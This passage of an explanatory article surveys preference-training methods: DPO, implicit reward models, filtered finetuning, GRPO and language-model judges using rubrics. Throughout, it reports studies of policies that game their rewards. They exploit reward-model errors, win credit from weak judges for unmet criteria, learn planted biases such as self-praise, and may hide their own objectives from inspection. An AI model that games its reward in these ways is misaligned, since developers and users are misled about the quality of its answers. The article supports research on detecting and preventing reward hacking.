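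These results favour Gleave's prediction over the critic's, because overoptimisation persisted without the reward model. The critic was right in a narrower sense, because the cause is different. Reinforcement learning tries out new responses and reinforces those that the reward model overrates, so it actively finds errors. Basic DPO doesn't try out new responses, but its policy drifts into ones that the comparisons leave unconstrained, and the training signal improves while quality falls. Rafailov and colleagues say that reward hacking isn't well defined for such methods. The practical outcome is similar, but a DPO policy has less opportunity to discover an exploit that requires many attempts.

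The study used GPT-4's preferences in place of people's, so it couldn't reveal errors that GPT-4 shares with the policies. Its main results come from one summarisation dataset, though the researchers saw similar trends with a Gemma model and with a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. They also didn't run reinforcement learning for comparison.

The experiment doesn't address errors of judgement, and DPO offers no protection against them, because its loss favours whatever won the votes.

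### How well implicit rewards judge new responses

An implicit reward can score any response, so researchers can test it on unfamiliar pairs as they would an ordinary reward model. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of reward from the same three language models, which had 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each training run used one of three preference datasets, and they tested the result on new pairs from that dataset and from five others.

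On new pairs from the same dataset, the explicit reward model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, which is nearly a tie. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. Lin and colleagues found that the implicit reward lost 3% accuracy on average and 7% at most. The explicit model also did better when they changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when they changed only which language model had written the responses.

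Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. Explicit and implicit reward models can share the same network, data and loss, and differ only in how they compute the score. An explicit reward model scores the network's representation of the whole response. That representation tends to reflect meaning, so what the model learns about one response carries over to others with the same meaning. An implicit reward model computes its score from the probabilities of the response's specific tokens, and those probabilities compete with one another.

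Suppose a policy answers a question with "Yes", "Certainly", "No" or "Never", each 25% of the time, and people prefer "Yes" to "No". Training might raise "Yes" to 67% and lower "No" to 3%. "Certainly" and "Never" then split the remaining 30% equally, so both fall to 15%, even though "Certainly" means the same as "Yes". These two answers have the same implicit reward, so the policy has learned nothing about which one people would prefer.

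Razin and colleagues prove that when responses are one token long and the network's internal representations stay fixed, the implicit reward's accuracy on tokens outside the training data stays at 50%, however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can rank the same tokens correctly if the representations separate agreement from disagreement.

With longer responses, the implicit reward can even reverse the preference it was trained on. The researchers trained four small language models to prefer four hand-written statements of agreement to four statements of disagreement. Both the explicit and implicit reward models learned to rank these perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the statements, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only 2% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

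In more realistic tests, the team trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either general chat or mathematics. They then tested the models on three kinds of new pairs: those similar to the training pairs, those with the same kind of content in different wording, and those from another subject. For chat, they varied the wording by paraphrasing the responses or translating them into French and Spanish. The table shows average accuracy.

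| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Different wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit rewards held up much better when the wording changed, as the theory predicts. But implicit rewards were ten points better at judging mathematics and code after training on chat, so they don't always generalise worse. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for this result. Lin and colleagues' results fit the same pattern, because they tested mainly chat, instructions and summaries, where changes of wording probably mattered more than changes of subject. On familiar chat data, one study found a tie and the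 other a ten-point gap. The studies used different language models and training settings, and neither study explains the difference.

Razin and colleagues show that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to produce them, which is often harder. Some researchers had suggested as another cause that the model might have to learn both, because raising a response's implicit reward also makes the policy more likely to write it. But the policy can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With a margin of 1 and a β of 0.5, that factor is 7.4, so a policy that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of a correct answer would still almost never give one.

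They confirmed this with a puzzle whose solution is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model picked the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs and the explicit model in 98.0%, yet the policy behind the implicit model never produced a correct route.

This finding concerns only the accuracy of the two rewards. After DPO, developers use the policy, which could still be at a disadvantage if producing good answers is harder than checking them. Razin and colleagues suggest that reliance on wording may be a further disadvantage, because a policy can learn which phrases appear in preferred answers without learning why those answers were preferred.

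### Putting a reward model back

One way to address these weaknesses is to combine DPO with an explicit reward model. In iterative DPO, the policy writes new responses, a reward model labels the better response in each pair, and DPO trains the policy on these pairs. If the policy starts to write C, C will appear in the next round of comparisons, and the loss will then include it.

Either an explicit reward model or the policy's own implicit reward can supply the labels for further rounds of DPO. Lin and colleagues compared the two on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's and corrects for length. The win rate was 5.9% before preference training and 10.1% after ordinary DPO. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9% with labels from the explicit model and to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward. This was a single small model, but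 the gap is what we would expect if the implicit reward judges new responses less well.

Reward-model distillation, the method that Fisch and colleagues propose, uses the explicit model's scores as well as its ranking. Developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons and score all the training responses once. They then train the policy so that its implicit rewards differ by the same amount as the scores, minimising

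(difference in scores − difference in implicit rewards)²

If the reward model has learned from many similar comparisons to score A 0.85 higher than B, the policy is trained towards that gap even when the data contain only one vote on this pair. The odds have a finite target, as under IPO, but the target can differ from pair to pair.

The method also works on pairs that no person has compared, so developers can add response C to the data. If the reward model scores C at 0, the difference between A and C should be 0.85. The difference is −2.8 in the policy that mostly writes C, so its loss on this pair is about 13, while the policy that mostly writes A has a loss of practically zero. Fisch and colleagues prove that with sufficiently diverse responses, minimising this loss is equivalent to maximising the usual KL-penalised reward. Training remains almost as simple as DPO, since the policy doesn't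 have to generate responses during training.

Distillation also copies the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model scores C at 3.85, the policy will learn to write C 93% of the time, as it would under ideal reinforcement learning. Fisch and colleagues therefore propose a pessimistic version. It uses a family of reward models that all fit the comparisons reasonably well, and maximises the improvement under the least favourable one. They show that this amounts to adding another KL penalty to the distillation loss.

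In the paper's experiments, distillation performed about as well as DPO and IPO when the preference data were unbiased and significantly better when the data were biased, especially in the pessimistic version. The protection depends on at least one reward model in the family being approximately right, so it would fail if every reward model that fits the comparisons overrates C.

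## What does finetuning on approved outputs gain and lose?

Reinforcement learning and DPO make some responses more likely and others less likely. Imitation finetuning only makes approved outputs more likely, using a loss of −ln π(output) for each one.

Leaving out bad outputs makes training stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, points out that the objective then has an upper limit, because the log-probability of a good output can't rise above 0, whereas that of a bad output can fall without limit. A DPO policy can also reduce its loss while moving probability from A to C, a response nobody has judged. Imitation finetuning avoids this because its loss falls only when the approved outputs become more likely overall. But the policy learns nothing from the outputs people rejected.

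### Where the approved outputs come from

People can write the outputs themselves, and these demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced on its own. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions by sending commands to a text-based web browser. Pretraining on ordinary text doesn't teach a model the format of these commands, so the team recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser.

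Developers can also ask people to rate the model's own outputs, then finetune the model on the highly rated ones. OpenAI called its version of this FeedME. If people compare outputs instead of rating them, developers can finetune the model on the preferred output in each pair. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls this Binary FeedME.

A stricter selection needs more outputs than people can read, so developers use a reward model to choose among them. In expert iteration, they finetune the policy on the outputs selected by best-of-n sampling. If a program can check the answers, developers often finetune on every response that passes, which is called rejection-sampling finetuning.

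Quality labels let the policy learn from rejected outputs too. Developers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each output during training, then supply the "good" marker when people use the model. In the 70–30 vote, the winners are 70 copies of A and 30 of B, and the losers are the reverse. The policy therefore learns to write A 70% of the time after "good" and 30% after "bad". Korbak and colleagues applied this idea to the first stage of training in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023).

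Written critiques can improve an output before the policy learns from it. A person explains what is wrong with a response, a language model revises it, and developers finetune the policy on the revision, as in Scheurer et al. (2023). The revision may be better than anything the policy would have written on its own, but it can still contain mistakes the critique missed.

### Approval as a reward of 1 or 0

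Training on approved samples is a simple form of reinforcement learning. For each response that the policy has just generated, a policy-gradient algorithm multiplies the gradient of ln π(response) by the reward, much as the COACH algorithm does with live human feedback. If approved responses have a reward of 1 and rejected ones a reward of 0, the rejected ones contribute nothing to the update, and each approved one contributes the gradient of ln π(response), as it would in finetuning.

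*STaR* (2022) finetunes a language model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning leads to a correct answer. The paper describes this method as an approximation to a policy gradient, partly because it takes many training steps on the same batch of outputs. After the first step, those outputs no longer come from the current policy.

Repeating the process makes the selection stronger. Suppose people approve of A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and the policy starts by writing each equally often. If it learns to imitate the approved outputs perfectly, each round multiplies the odds of A over B by 7/3, so the policy writes A 70% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 93% after three. Two rounds give the same policy as ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty weight of 0.5, and k rounds correspond to a weight of 1/k. Limiting the number of rounds therefore has the same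 effect as a KL penalty, although filtering has no explicit one.

The policy can also exploit the filter's errors. The next table adds response C, which the policy writes 2% of the time at first. People would approve of C only 30% of the time, but the filter always passes it.

| Rounds of filtering | Share of A | Share of C | Outputs the filter passes | Outputs people would approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
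| 0 | 49% | 2% | 51% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 4% | 60% | 57% |
| 3 | 83% | 10% | 70% | 63% |
| 10 | 41% | 59% | 88% | 46% |
| 20 | 2% | 98% | 99% | 31% |

Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall in reinforcement learning. Dubois and colleagues saw it with real human comparisons when they tested expert iteration, best-of-n sampling and the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO. As these methods raised the reward model's score, people preferred the outputs more often at first, then less often.

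### How far one round can move the policy

For a single round of best-of-n selection, developers can calculate a limit on the change in advance. The KL divergence from the original policy is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the limit is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the formula uses natural logarithms. For n = 1,024, it is only 5.9 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound on the divergence. Researchers had often treated it as exact. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the model always write the better one, so the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, however large n is. The formula is accurate when each possible response is so unlikely that the n samples almost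 never contain duplicates, as is typical of long texts.

They also proved that a response chosen from n samples beats a fresh one from the original model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as measured by the reward used to choose it. This limit is 94% for n = 16 and 98% for n = 64, so additional samples soon make little difference on this measure.

The KL bound holds no matter how wrong the reward model is. In the example where the reward model overrates C, a set of 16 samples includes C 28% of the time, so a policy that perfectly imitates the winners writes C 28% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the same scores, with a penalty weight of 0.5, produced a policy that writes C 93% of the time.

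A second round removes most of this protection. Choosing the best of 16 responses from a policy that already imitates the best of 16 is equivalent to choosing the best of 256 from the original policy, which raises C's share to 99%.

### Less incentive to exploit a helper

The argument that imitation is safer than reinforcement learning is about incentives. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* considers training methods in which a "helper" system, such as a reward model, helps train or check the main system. Its subjective ratings are as follows.

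| Method | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help to supervise the main system | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that only audit the system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

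Imitation training teaches the policy to match the distribution of a set of demonstrations. It doesn't favor an output that would fool a reward model unless that output resembles the demonstrations. The closest equivalent to reward hacking is overfitting, in which the policy learns accidental details of the data. According to the essay, overfitting is relatively harmless, but there is still some risk that a policy will develop its own objective and hide it from developers' inspection tools.

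This argument applies best to a fixed set of human demonstrations. When a reward model selects the outputs, one round of finetuning copies any errors the reward model missed, and further rounds favour outputs that exploit its mistakes. The low rating for incentive so becomes harder to justify with each round.

Imitation also copies errors of judgement. If the demonstrations contain a common misconception, the training objective favours repeating it, even with unlimited data and computing. Nakano and colleagues call any false statement that the objective favours in this way an imitative falsehood.

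### Does imitation stop at human performance?

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also says that imitation "maxes out at around human performance". If a policy copied its demonstrators perfectly, judges couldn't tell its answers from theirs and would prefer each about half the time.

In the online discussion of the essay, the critic who trusted fresh labels objected that a model may need to be smarter than the people it imitates to model them well. This is plausible, because knowing both the right answer to a question and the mistakes each kind of person makes helps a model predict the answers of many different people. The model might then know more than any one of them.

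But a model can have an ability without using it. Imitation trains the policy to make its demonstrators' mistakes as often as they do, even if it could avoid them. To get better answers, developers need a signal that favours them over typical ones. The critic expected RLHF to provide that signal, so the objection is a reason to think that a little reinforcement learning could take a model past human performance, but it doesn't show that imitation alone would.

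Imitation alone can do better than its demonstrators in one way, by less often making the mistakes that people make inconsistently. Suppose each demonstrator gives the right answer 70% of the time. A model that always gives the most common answer would match a demonstrator 70% of the time and beat them the other 30%. If ties count as half a win, judges would prefer the model 65% of the time. But if 70% of the answers contained the same mistake, the model would always make it.

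WebGPT provides some evidence on how well imitation alone can do. Its best version was first trained to imitate human demonstrators, then wrote 64 answers to each question and used a reward model to choose one. People preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues conclude that human feedback was essential, since they wouldn't expect imitation alone to exceed 50%, except possibly by being less noisy.

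The imitation model was probably well below that limit, and was held back more immediately by how well it learned from the data it had. People preferred the best version's answers to the imitation model's 68% of the time. If their preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, these two results imply they would have preferred the imitation model's answers to the demonstrators' only about 37% of the time. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the number of demonstrations raised the imitation model's score by about 0.13, on a scale where a difference of 1 means a 73% preference. At that rate, matching the demonstrators would have taken about four more doublings, or nearly 100,000 demonstrations.

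### Comparisons using human judgements

WebGPT also included an early comparison of selection with reinforcement learning. Nakano and colleagues trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons, then used it both to select the highest-scoring of 64 answers from the imitation model and to train a policy by reinforcement learning. People preferred the selected answer to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time, but preferred the reinforcement learning policy's answer to it 58% of the time. Combining the two methods did little better than selection alone.

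The researchers suggest several reasons. With 64 attempts, the model could visit many more websites before judging what it had found. The reward model had learned mainly from outputs of the imitation model and of best-of-n selection, so it may have been easier for reinforcement learning to exploit. Reinforcement learning also reduces the variety of a policy's outputs, which leaves less to choose from when developers combine the methods. Carefully tuning the imitation model also closed much of the initial gap between it and reinforcement learning.

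However, best-of-64 selection requires generating 64 answers each time someone asks a question. Finetuning on the selected answers should avoid this by teaching the policy to write such answers at the first attempt. Dubois and colleagues tested whether it does.

The researchers finetuned LLaMA 7B, a language model from 2023, on 10,000 example answers. Crowdworkers then compared pairs of its responses to another 10,000 instructions. The researchers used these comparisons to train further versions, and people compared each version's answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions. The researchers also ran the whole process with language models simulating the crowdworkers. The table shows how often the judges preferred each version to text-davinci-003.

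| Method | Human training and judging | Simulated training and judging |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| DPO | not tested | 46.8% |
| Best of 1,024 responses, no further training | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| Expert iteration | 45.7% | 41.9% |
| Starting model, finetuned on 10,000 examples | 44.3% | 36.7% |
| Binary FeedME | 37.9% | 36.6% |
| Quality labels | not tested | 32.4% |

Finetuning on example answers raised LLaMA 7B's win rate in human comparisons from 6.5% to 44.3%, the largest gain of any training stage. Using more examples didn't raise it further, and a model finetuned on 52,000 examples won 40.7%.

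Expert iteration gave little of the benefit of best-of-n selection, which suggests that learning to write the best of many answers in one attempt is harder than recognising it. When humans judged the responses, expert iteration was 1.4 percentage points better than the starting model, while selecting from 1,024 responses was 6.4 points better. The standard errors are about 1.7 points, so the gain from expert iteration could be due to chance.

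Binary FeedME did worse than the starting model with human judges and no better with simulated ones. Its selection is very weak because it keeps the better of only two responses, and a single person's noisy judgement chooses between them. The best-of-n formula limits the ideal change from this selection to 0.19 nats. Training with quality labels, which also used the comparisons without a reward model, did even worse in simulation. Dubois and colleagues took this as a sign that fitting a reward model may be important. DPO complicates that conclusion because it did as well as PPO in simulation without a reward model.

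The higher win rates may be partly due to longer answers. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters, and choosing the best of 16 raised the average to 570. PPO also made answers longer, and both the crowdworkers and the simulated judges tended to prefer long answers.

These experiments used models and training methods that are now old. Newer studies compare filtering with reinforcement learning on problems where a program checks the answer. Those checks remove most errors in the reward, so the studies test how well each method learns from a nearly perfect signal but not how it responds to mistaken human judgements.

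### How much the discarded failures matter

The newer studies usually compare filtering with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the policy writes several answers to each problem, and training gives each answer the weight

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy answers a hard problem correctly in 2 of 8 attempts and an easy one in 7 of 8, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. GRPO gives each correct answer a weight of 1.73 on the hard problem and 0.38 on the easy one. It gives each wrong answer a weight of −0.58 on the hard problem and −2.65 on the easy one. If all eight answers to a problem are right or all are wrong, every weight is 0.

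Rejection-sampling finetuning gives every correct answer the same weight, so the easy problem contributes 7 examples and the hard one only 2. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) notes that generating the same number of answers for every prompt tends to bias the accepted data towards easy prompts.

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that filtering can nevertheless come close to reinforcement learning in accuracy. They trained two language models on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration of their filtering method, RAFT, the latest version of the model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems and was trained only on the correct ones. RAFT++ also corrects for using slightly outdated samples and limits the effect of each update. The table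 shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | LLaMA-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++, which trains only on correct answers, learned faster than GRPO at first, but GRPO later overtook it. Leaving out wrong answers quickly made the policy's outputs less varied, so it explored fewer solutions. Xiong and colleagues found that GRPO's main advantage over a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm came from ignoring problems where every answer was wrong. Learning from failures did not always help, and on these problems it could do serious harm.

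In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) found a much larger gap when training data were scarce. The study trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on up to 100 counting problems. For finetuning, the original model wrote 192 answers to each problem, and Chaudhry kept the correct ones. GRPO instead sampled new answers from the current policy at each of its 300 steps.

When the training problems were ones the original model sometimes solved, GRPO reached 77.8% accuracy on the test set and finetuning reached 66.9%. The original model scored 67.3%, so one round of finetuning hardly changed its accuracy. With two other sets of training problems, GRPO led by 8.4 and 9.2 percentage points. The comparison favoured finetuning in one respect, because Chaudhry tried nine combinations of finetuning settings for each set of training problems but ran GRPO with a single recipe.

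Hard problems accounted for between 56% and 85% of GRPO's gain, depending on the training set. They made up 34 of the 100 problems in the mixed training set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers used for finetuning. Limiting the number of answers per problem might therefore have narrowed the gap, but Chaudhry didn't test this.

Fresh samples explain part of the difference. When Chaudhry repeated the filtering for three rounds, sampling from the latest policy each time, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, closing 3.2 of the 10.9 points between finetuning and GRPO. The rest could come from GRPO's learning from wrong answers, its more frequent sampling, or other differences in training. The 3.2-point gain is uncertain, because testing the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points.

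The two studies are compatible, because RAFT drew on hundreds of thousands of problems and took new samples in every iteration, while Chaudhry's basic method trained repeatedly on one batch of answers to at most 100 problems. They suggest that filtering can compete with reinforcement learning when it has many problems and fresh outputs. Doing this with human judgements takes a lot of work, because people or a model standing in for them must judge each new batch.

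Chaudhry's results also bear on the critic's claim that training brings out abilities a model already has. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the original model solved 98% of them at least once, and neither GRPO nor finetuning raised this figure. GRPO made the model much more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. The practical limit of filtered finetuning therefore depends on the best outputs the model sometimes produces and on whether the filter can recognise them. This limit can be above or below human performance.

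Developers can also combine the methods. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for tasks in the physical world, trained with rejection-sampling finetuning between two stages of reinforcement learning. The policy from the first stage writes four chains of reasoning for each question, and a language model rejects those that are incoherent, repetitive or poorly grounded in the image. The developers then train a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the rest and use it to start the second stage. The selection also favours questions where the answers agree, which removes many lucky guesses but keeps mistakes that the policy makes every time.

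## Can a language model act as the judge?

A language model that follows instructions well can also evaluate text. Developers can use one to filter outputs or supply the reward, without first collecting the thousands of human comparisons that a reward model needs. But the policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, just as it can exploit a reward model's. It can also exploit anything the judge's instructions leave out.

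### From a score to a written verdict

A language-model judge writes out its evaluation, while a scalar reward model outputs only a number. The judge can reason through the answer or check it against a list of criteria before giving a verdict, which the training program then extracts from the text.

A scalar reward model has to learn people's standards from many judgements of outputs, but developers can give a language model judge those standards in writing, as general principles or as a rubric for each prompt. They can also finetune the judge on examples of good verdicts. If the policy starts to flatter users, they can add a criterion against flattery instead of collecting new comparisons. They can read the judge's explanations too, although an explanation may not show what determined the verdict. A judge takes more computation to run than a scalar reward model because it has to write text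 for each answer.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of written criteria as rewards to Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022. Constitutional AI applies one fixed set of principles to every task. A language model decides which of two outputs follows the principles better, and developers train a reward model on its choices. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the general term for replacing people's judgements with a model's.

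Generative reward models don't need a separate scorer, because their written verdict is the reward. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier researchers found that models trained to explain their reasoning before judging each step of a solution did better than models that output scores. Rubric rewards also give the judge a separate list of criteria for each prompt. This lets developers use reinforcement learning in subjects such as medicine, where no program can check whether an answer is good.

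### Scoring one answer against a rubric

Each criterion in a rubric has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should contain and negative for something it should avoid. The judge decides whether each criterion describes the answer. In the version that Mahmoud and colleagues use, the reward is

(weights of desired features present + weights of undesired features absent) / total of all weights

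The formula ignores the minus signs of negative weights, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a parent asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. The policy answers that it mostly affects children aged 1 to 4, because their ligaments are looser, and then describes how doctors treat it. The table shows how this answer scores against an invented rubric.

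| Criterion | Weight | Does it describe the answer? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the injury is most common from ages 1 to 4 | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Says it peaks between ages 2 and 3 | 3 | No | 0 |
| Explains that young children's ligaments are looser | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Gives unrelated advice about treatment | −2 | Yes | 0 |

The answer earns 7 of 12 points, or a reward of 0.58. Leaving out the treatment advice would raise this to 0.75.

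The reward can be wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the criteria leave something out. If the judge wrongly accepted "aged 1 to 4" as close enough to a peak between 2 and 3, the reward would rise to 0.83. If the answer also claimed that only boys get the injury, the reward would stay at 0.58, because no criterion covers that claim. Both are prediction errors, since people who knew the facts would not score the answers this way, but a better judge would fix only the first.

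### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the two kinds of error separately. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection that a program generated from reference answers, so no person judged the model's outputs during training.

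In each subject, the team trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the answers against the same rubrics, and its grades served as the gold reward. The panel members' grades matched those of human experts about as closely as human graders' match one another.

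On answers written before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors were in crediting criteria that the answers didn't meet. In science, it wrongly credited 20% of the criteria and wrongly rejected 4%. Developers still use judges like GPT-4o-mini partly because they are much cheaper to run.

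Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the last check. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Subject | Training judge | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Science | Weak | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
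| Science | Strong | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of medical training, about two-thirds of the improvements that the weak judge newly credited were ones no panel member could find. This estimate is cautious because one panel member's approval was enough to count a credit as genuine. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in medicine under the weak judge.

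The researchers also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

To find out what the policies were exploiting, the team used GPT-5.4 to describe 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and grouped the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer left unstated, and in 29% it accepted an answer on the right topic that did not make the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both. The proportions also barely changed during training, as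 the policies produced more answers that triggered the same kinds of error.

Checking every answer with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They had the policy write answers with the rubrics in its prompt, then compared how probable those answers were with and without the rubrics. If the two probabilities are close, the policy already writes much as it would with the rubrics. Within each run, this measure correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising almost to the end, so it gave no signal to stop.

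### A correct judge with an incomplete rubric

A strong judge did not guarantee better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from before and after medical training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when it did not. The table shows how the panel's ratings without the rubric changed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

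| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that criteria rewarding the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that checked whether claims were true or that prohibited something. It is easier to list the facts a good answer needs than all the ways an answer might mislead.

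Training raised the share of presence criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share for the other group of criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would prevent the decline.

The strong judge still reduced the fall in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The HealthBench score rose under the strong judge even though overall quality fell. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and 76% of their weight is on whether something is present in the answer, so it can miss the same faults as the reward.

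The panel without rubrics may have made its own errors, but language-model judges often favour long answers, and that bias would have made the trained policy look better. The team trained each policy only once, so the exact size of the decline is uncertain.

### Which biases a policy finds first

Ordinary judges have many biases, so researchers can't easily tell which one a policy is exploiting or when it began doing so. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CHERRL, a test environment with known biases planted in the judge.

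The team trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with GRPO. One judge scored each answer against its rubric, and the team called this score the clean reward. A second judge added 0.5 to the reward if the answer contained one particular feature: certain words, a blessing phrase, praise for the answer itself, or a fixed output format. The team tested each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset of instructions with detailed requirements.

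The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. To determine when exploitation began, the researchers tracked how far the total reward had risen above the clean reward and how many high-scoring answers contained the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting step.

| Dataset | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio in early training | Step when exploitation began |
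|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Output format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrase | 1.02 | 68 |

The odds ratio shows whether a feature was more common in good or bad answers during the first 60 steps, before exploitation began. If 20% of good answers and 10% of bad ones contained the feature, the odds would be 20 to 80 and 10 to 90, giving a ratio of 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in bad answers.

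On both datasets, the policy found a bias sooner when the odds ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that if a feature often appears in good answers, rewarding those answers also makes the feature more common. The policy then receives the bonus more often, which reinforces the feature further. If a feature appears mainly in bad answers, rewarding quality makes the feature less common, so the policy takes longer to find the bias.

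This explanation is tentative because it comes from only six runs with one small policy. The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is, and the researchers think rarity may be why the policy never exploited the blessing phrase on VerInstruct or the output format on HealthBench.

A bias that took longer to find could still do more harm. Training without a planted bias raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bonus instead lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1, a worse result than with either of the other two biases that the policy exploited.

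Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent to find when exploitation began, using training logs that didn't show the clean reward. Its better version compared early and late answers, which can reveal a phrase that looks harmless in one answer but suspicious once it spreads through the policy's outputs. This version found exploitation in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps in locating the start. Two monitors that examined the logs one step at a time each missed exploitation in three of the six runs.

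### Changing which criteria count

If a judge uses the same criteria at every step, a trick that satisfies one of them earns a reward every time. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose randomly removing some criteria at each step before calculating the reward. The same criteria are used for all answers to a prompt, so their rewards remain comparable.

Suppose an answer scores well only because its stock disclaimer satisfies one heavily weighted criterion. It loses its advantage whenever that criterion is missing, while an answer that is better in many respects keeps most of its advantage whichever criteria remain. The relative value of each criterion stays the same on average, but tricks that depend on a single criterion earn reward less reliably.

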